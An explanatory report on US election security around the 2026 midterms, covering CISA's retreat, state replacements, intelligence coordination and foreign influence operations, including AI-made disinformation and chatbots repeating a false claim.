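A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and report the findings so that they could go to the White House, according to two former administration officials. Mannix and Clark (2026) reported the officials' account for ProPublica in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine*.

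CISA never did what the appointees asked. Its employees repeatedly told them it was impossible, partly because Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had just laid off the people who could have done it, and the appointees eventually stopped asking.

Looking for flaws in voting machines is ordinary security work, and CISA had long worked with their manufacturers. But the appointees told CISA not to inform the manufacturer of any flaws it found, contrary to its usual practice. That would leave the flaws unfixed while allowing the White House to cite them whenever it wished. One of the former officials suspected that the aim was to have something in reserve "to invalidate any [election] results they don't like." No public document confirms this.

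The story became public only in October 2026, after many of CISA's partners had lost trust in the agency. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had cut back on sharing sensitive information with CISA. Some in the industry feared that the government could expose or misuse what they revealed about their weaknesses. In 2026, the administration also declassified records about the 2020 election, including sensitive material that states had given CISA. Mannix and Clark quote a former senior cybersecurity official, now an adviser to state governments, who thought states would stop giving the agency information, perhaps permanently.

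### How states replaced the services

States bought some of the lost services and built others themselves. The EI-ISAC survived by charging for membership, and by July 2026 it had members in 44 states. Some states paid for all their local offices. In others, each office had to buy its own membership, so poorer counties were more likely to go without. Paul Lux, the Florida election supervisor who chairs the EI-ISAC, hoped to make arrangements for small offices that could not afford the fees. He also planned to reopen the situation room with private vendors.

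Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. California's election offices turned to state agencies, and Georgia did much of its scanning through its emergency management agency. Warner hired a former CISA official as his chief information officer. In Iowa, Secretary of State Paul Pate, a Republican, had his staff learn from CISA how to run emergency exercises and then teach others. That left the state better prepared when the help stopped, though Pate still said cybersecurity costs had "just gone crazy."

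Former CISA specialists offered some help for free through technology companies and nonprofits. But about two dozen states have banned private funding of elections in reaction to donations from Mark Zuckerberg's foundation in 2020, and at least some of those laws also block free services.

On June 23, 2025, during CISA's withdrawal, hackers broke into Arizona's online candidate portal and replaced candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. Security officials were moderately confident that the hackers were Iranian or tied to Iran. *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), a report by the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, describes how state agencies and the National Guard contained the breach, which did not affect voter registration data or vote counting. Arizona notified DHS but, according to the report, received no meaningful help from CISA. The state later approved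 $650,000 for temporary monitoring.

Adrian Fontes, Arizona's Democratic secretary of state, wrote to DHS and CISA in March 2025 and February 2026 to ask what help was still available, and his office says it got no answer. But the office was seeking $32 million in federal money when it published its report, and much of the report is about the state legislature, which had not funded most of the office's modernization requests since 2023. Attackers got in through one of the state's aging systems, and CISA's help might not have stopped them.

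The replacements were uneven. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* reports that 75% of state and local election officials in a Brennan Center survey said their governments had not provided enough money or other resources to fill the gap. Intelligence briefings were the hardest service to replace because, as Simon put it, they are "not something that we can just go to a store and buy."

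### The return in 2026

In April 2026, the administration proposed a 2027 budget that would end CISA's election security program, as its 2026 proposal would have done. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan would cut $386 million and 867 positions across the agency, leaving 2,865 positions. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) put the net cut at about $360 million. Since CISA had only about 2,500 people in mid-2025, many of the positions may already have been vacant.

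Congress provided $39.61 million for election security in 2026 and directed CISA to bring back the regional advisers and keep the EI-ISAC running. By September 2, CISA had given none of the money to the EI-ISAC, according to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026).

The administration changed course in July, when the new homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, announced that CISA would help states before the midterms. The agency began reassigning staff as liaisons to election officials. But Sneed and colleagues reported that a CISA official had privately told congressional staff the agency had lost too many people to provide its normal election help by November. Mullin also threatened to withhold federal grants from states that refused to run their voter rolls through a DHS database, and to prosecute election officials who did not cooperate.

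That threat came up on August 10, when CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined a call with state election officials. One asked why they should trust an agency whose boss wanted to jail them, according to Landers and Adams of PBS. CISA promised cybersecurity and physical assessments on request, but some officials found the agency noncommittal about exercises, penetration tests and intelligence briefings. Another official said the call felt like "security theater." Simon appreciated the attempt to rebuild relations but said states had already found other partners. Fontes said the CISA officials admitted it was too late to do anything for 2026.

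CISA published its plan on September 24, 40 days before the election and more than a month after Mullin had promised it. The 13-page document listed the free services the agency could offer and threats ranging from hacked voter databases to bomb threats. CISA wrote that DHS had "consistently supported" those services. Swenson (2026), in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*, found that numerous state officials disagreed, saying live exercises and penetration tests had not been available. David Becker, who runs the nonpartisan Center for Election Innovation and Research, called the plan a positive step but perhaps a performative one, since no state, "red or blue," was still counting on federal help.

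*Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day. In 2024, CISA had set up a war room to share intelligence with state and local officials and had briefed reporters every few hours. But on the eve of the 2026 vote, The New York Times reported that the agency would be "largely absent" (quoted in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

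## Whether warnings still reached election officials, companies and voters in 2026

By the 2026 midterms, the federal government was still collecting intelligence on foreign influence operations and still had officials assigned to assess it, but it had more trouble getting warnings to the people who could use them. Just before the vote, CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and reported that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). CNN also reported that intelligence officials were tracking familiar efforts by Russia, China and Iran.

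### Collecting and assessing the intelligence

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had run a joint team called the Election Security Group in every federal election cycle since 2020. The group shared intelligence and struck back at foreign operators. Lyngaas reports in *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections* that the group oversaw operations against Iranian hackers in 2020 and Russian propaganda companies in 2024.

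In late April 2026, the Election Security Group (ESG) was still dormant. Former Cyber Command officials said that by then it would normally have had staff and been briefing Congress. General Joshua Rudd, the new head of the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators, "I don't know that an ESG has been established yet," but said the agencies were prepared to set one up. The NSA said it had named an election lead to represent it in ODNI's work, and Cyber Command said it regularly acted against foreign hackers. Neither agency would tell CNN whether the group was active. Former officials from both agencies said they had other tools against election threats, so the delay did not mean that intelligence collection had stopped.

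A few weeks later, The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that the two agencies would probably revive the group and would soon send plans to Gabbard and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Neither agency appears to have publicly confirmed that the group was working before the election, but much of its work is secret, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that it wasn't. If the agencies did revive the group, it started later than usual.

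ODNI was also slow to put someone in charge of combining the agencies' findings. For months, it was unclear whether it had an election threats executive. By May, Gabbard had given the job jointly to Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi, the deputy director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. According to Nextgov/FCW's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026), the executive typically oversees a group of experts who analyze intelligence on foreign interference. Mastro and Cangialosi told congressional aides that ODNI would keep its existing procedure for deciding when to notify people about a foreign operation.

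Choosing these two made sense in principle because their offices had taken over much of the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work in the 2025 reorganization. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argues that the reorganization fragmented that work, but gives no example of a threat that analysts missed as a result.

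Turnover was also a problem. ODNI had three leaders in about six months: Gabbard, then William Pulte as acting director by late June, and Jay Clayton by October. In PBS News' *Election officials sound alarm over political interference in midterms*, Jen Fifield of ProPublica said that about 75 or more people who worked on elections had left Homeland Security, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. Her count includes lawyers who brought voting-rights cases, so it overstates the loss of people who worked on foreign threats.

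The intelligence agencies' annual public report on worldwide threats, released in March, left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade. The 2025 edition, also released under Gabbard, had warned that foreign powers would use AI to aim disinformation at American voters. The agencies gave Congress a classified assessment of foreign election threats seven months after the March report, so the omission does not show that analysts had stopped following the subject.

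### Briefing Congress

Gabbard's spokeswoman, Olivia Coleman, said in the spring that ODNI was giving "robust briefings, on par with efforts traditionally carried out during election years." On July 2, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Pulte that their committee had received only one staff-level briefing on threats to the 2026 elections. This was probably the one Mastro and Cangialosi held for committee aides in the spring. ODNI had also not given the committee a joint written assessment that all its members could read. One staff briefing by four months before an election is hard to describe as robust. Coleman may have been counting briefings for other audiences, but she gave no numbers.

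The Democrats also accused ODNI of missing two legal deadlines. A report on election vulnerabilities and foreign threats had been due on May 7, 180 days before the vote. ODNI had also not released a public version of the assessment of the 2024 election, which the agencies had finished on January 21, 2025. The Democrats read the law as requiring its release within 60 days of the end of the election cycle. The Biden administration had also been late, releasing the assessment of the 2022 election in December 2023, 13 months after the vote. By July 2026, the 2024 assessment was still unpublished about 20 months after the election.

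In October, Congress received a classified assessment of threats to the midterms. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate Intelligence Committees, described it to reporters on October 21. They said Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and weaken voters' confidence in the election (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes said the Russians were "throwing everything out there," including claims about voting machines, to create a sense of chaos. Both men suggested that Russia was using American support for Ukraine as a wedge issue but were vague about how explicit its efforts were.

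Himes said that China was again making targeted efforts at influence and that Iran and North Korea were active too. He and Warner gave much less detail about these countries than about Russia. They stressed that no country was trying to hack election infrastructure or tamper with votes. Himes went further and said nothing suggested "either the capability or the intent to do interference." That is a sweeping claim, given that hackers probably tied to Iran had defaced Arizona's candidate portal the year before, although they did not reach any voting system.

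This account comes from two members of the party that Russia was reportedly attacking, and the document is secret. But their claim that nobody was trying to hack the vote gave their side no obvious advantage over Russia, and it matches what the agencies had reported after earlier elections. It also contradicted Trump, who had warned in a televised address in July that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that his evidence was voter rolls that China had acquired legally.

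Himes and Warner also said their access had improved under Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). The House committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, had arranged another briefing for the following week. Congress was therefore better informed in late October than in July, but by then early voting had begun in some states.

### Telling election officials

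After the spring briefing, Warner asked what would happen if the intelligence agencies found something: "where's the distribution model to get it out to the local election officials?" The FBI and CISA had passed on such warnings before 2025, but by 2026 the FBI had disbanded its task force and CISA had lost its election team.

The FBI and CISA had also held classified briefings for election officials for years, but in January 2026 officials did not know whether these would continue, CNN (2026) reported. Paul Lux, the EI-ISAC's chair, said the briefings had let him "connect some dots" by making the threats more tangible. The FBI declined to comment on the future of the briefings. CISA did not answer directly, but said it had issued 38 joint cybersecurity advisories since January 2025 and would keep election officials informed of new issues. Such advisories help a county's technicians defend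 its network, but they are a poor substitute for telling officials what a foreign government is planning against their election.

CISA was still noncommittal about intelligence briefings when it spoke to the states in August. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's Democratic secretary of state and then a candidate for governor, said the states had been forced to rebuild their own networks against foreign interference, but "we can never replicate what the federal government has built and had done," according to OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026). States can tell one another about attacks on their own systems, but they do not gather intelligence abroad.

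Nobody has published a count of the warnings that reached election offices in 2024 or 2026. CNN based its finding that the channels were at their weakest since 2016 on interviews, and some officials may have received classified briefings they could not discuss. But the interviews match what state officials from both parties said about CISA's withdrawal.

### Telling companies, and what AI changes

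Companies reported a similar decline. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that sources described federal cooperation with both the states and industry as weakening. Neither Trump's censorship order nor the *Murthy* settlement required weaker cooperation.

AI made the gap matter more by giving foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive material. The Brennan Center notes that in 2024 they were already using it to make fake images and videos and to write posts and news articles. One person can now do work that used to need a staff of writers fluent in English. Fake websites are also cheap. The security company Check Point found about 1,300 newly registered web addresses containing the word "election" in January 2026 and nearly 3,000 containing "vote," according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related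 websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Many of these may be harmless, but someone has to check them to identify the harmful ones.

Technology companies can do some of the detection themselves. According to the Brennan Center, social media and AI companies have caught foreign operations in the past by spotting bots that act together and by watching for suspicious use of the connections that let bots produce AI-written content in bulk. OpenAI and Meta have published reports on foreign operations that used their services.

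A company sees only what happens on its own service, and operatives can avoid an AI company's checks by running a freely available model on their own computers. The Brennan Center thinks the federal government has a distinct advantage in detecting influence operations.

Public reports by companies and independent monitors were one of the main ways left for outsiders to follow foreign tactics. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relied on them for its overview in September. Companies publish these reports voluntarily, so they can stop at any time. The Brennan Center urged companies to report regularly on the size of influence campaigns and the steps taken to stop them. It also wanted the government to resume alerting platforms to the foreign activity it detected.

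### Naming Russia in public

Before the 2024 election, the agencies often warned the public. *Election Security Claims*, a memo from Senator Mark Warner's office, links to ODNI updates from roughly 100, 60, 45, 30 and 15 days before the vote, and to several joint statements with the FBI and CISA. The agencies do not appear to have published a similar series in 2026.

On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate, of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to Jessica Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The research company Graphika and other outside researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the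 Pennsylvania ballot video of 2024.

In the Pennsylvania case, federal agencies blamed Russia a little over a day after the video began to spread widely. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, looked for a statement by ODNI, the FBI or CISA blaming Russia for the Talarico video and had found none by the night of November 2, almost two weeks after the video appeared. Shalev writes a newsletter hostile to Trump and could have missed a statement, but a joint statement like the one in 2024 would have been hard to overlook.

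The agencies may have had reasons for staying silent. The Pennsylvania video attacked the voting process, which they have a clear duty to defend, while the Talarico video attacked a candidate. But in 2024, intelligence officials publicly warned about fake videos of Kamala Harris, so they were willing to warn the public about attacks on candidates then. The agencies may also have warned Talarico's campaign privately.

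Voters did hear about Russian activity from Himes and Warner, who told Politico that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports their warning and links the campaign to fake videos of celebrities urging people not to vote for Democrats. Republican voters can dismiss a warning from two Democrats about Russian attacks on Democrats more easily than one from agencies that answer to a Republican president.

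Chatbots also repeated false claims, a problem that hardly existed in 2024. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its claim, according to NewsGuard tests that Brandt cites. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the claim. Brandt blames a "data void," a period when a false claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

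Brandt wants AI companies to make their chatbots indicate when little information is available. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September, and *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation* (Dille, 2026) describes growing pressure on the companies as more Americans turn to AI for information. Prompt federal attribution would also help fill the information gap by giving journalists and chatbots an authoritative source to cite.

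### What former officials and the administration concluded

Former officials were mostly alarmed. Geoff Hale, the former CISA election specialist, called the system a "fractured shield," in a remark the Drudge Retort reproduced in *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). The description fits the evidence fairly well, since most of the system's parts survived somewhere but worked together less. Andrew Schoka, who worked at Cyber Command during the 2020 election, said the Election Security Group was the most impactful mission he had joined there.

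Jason Kikta, another critic quoted by Lyngaas, was more worried about false alarms. He said the bigger danger was "not what foreign actors do, but what Americans believe foreign actors did." The Democrats on the intelligence committees shared this fear. Warner wrote in March that the administration could release scraps of real intelligence out of context to justify taking control of elections. He and Himes asked Clayton and CIA Director John Ratcliffe to be available on election day in case Trump made unsupported claims. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) describes their preparations. An agency that the public trusts to announce real foreign operations is also more likely to be believed when it says there isn't one.

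The administration's defenders denied that it was neglecting foreign threats. Coleman said ODNI had "an expansive team of professionals" on the subject. Crawford defended Gabbard's presence at an FBI raid on a Georgia election office in January as a sign of closer attention to foreign adversaries. He also thought foreign operations could significantly influence races for Congress, even if they could not change a national result. That is a reason to take midterm operations seriously, but the raid was part of an investigation of the 2020 election and did nothing to get current warnings to the counties.

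### Election day and its limits as evidence

Election day, November 3, was mostly routine. *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) reported that the disruptions experts had feared, many of them from the administration itself, had not occurred. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote.

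One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator. Analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These accounts date from election day, when investigators had had little time to identify who was behind the incidents.

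The quiet election day is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. If the October assessment was right, no foreign government was trying to disrupt the voting, so the day hardly tested the defenses against interference. States had also spent more than a year replacing federal services. Influence operations happen mostly before election day, as with the Talarico video, and with fewer people looking for them, a lack of reports could mean either that there were few operations or that nobody noticed them.

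An election with many foreign operations would have been just as ambiguous. Russia, China and Iran all ran operations in 2024, when the federal programs were at full strength, and even without the cuts, cheaper AI and the war with Iran would have given foreign governments more means and motive in 2026. A rise in reported operations could also reflect better detection by companies. Nobody can isolate an operation's effect on voters, so even a close result in a race that Russia had targeted would not show that a federal warning could have changed it.

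Researchers could learn more about the warnings by comparing how long the agencies took to attribute each fake, how many election offices received a briefing, and whether targeted candidates heard from the FBI. The Talarico case suggests that public attribution has slowed, but it is only one case, and most of the other records are not public. The agencies' assessment of the midterms could document some of the foreign activity. ODNI should publish it by early January 2027 under the 60-day rule that the House Democrats cited.
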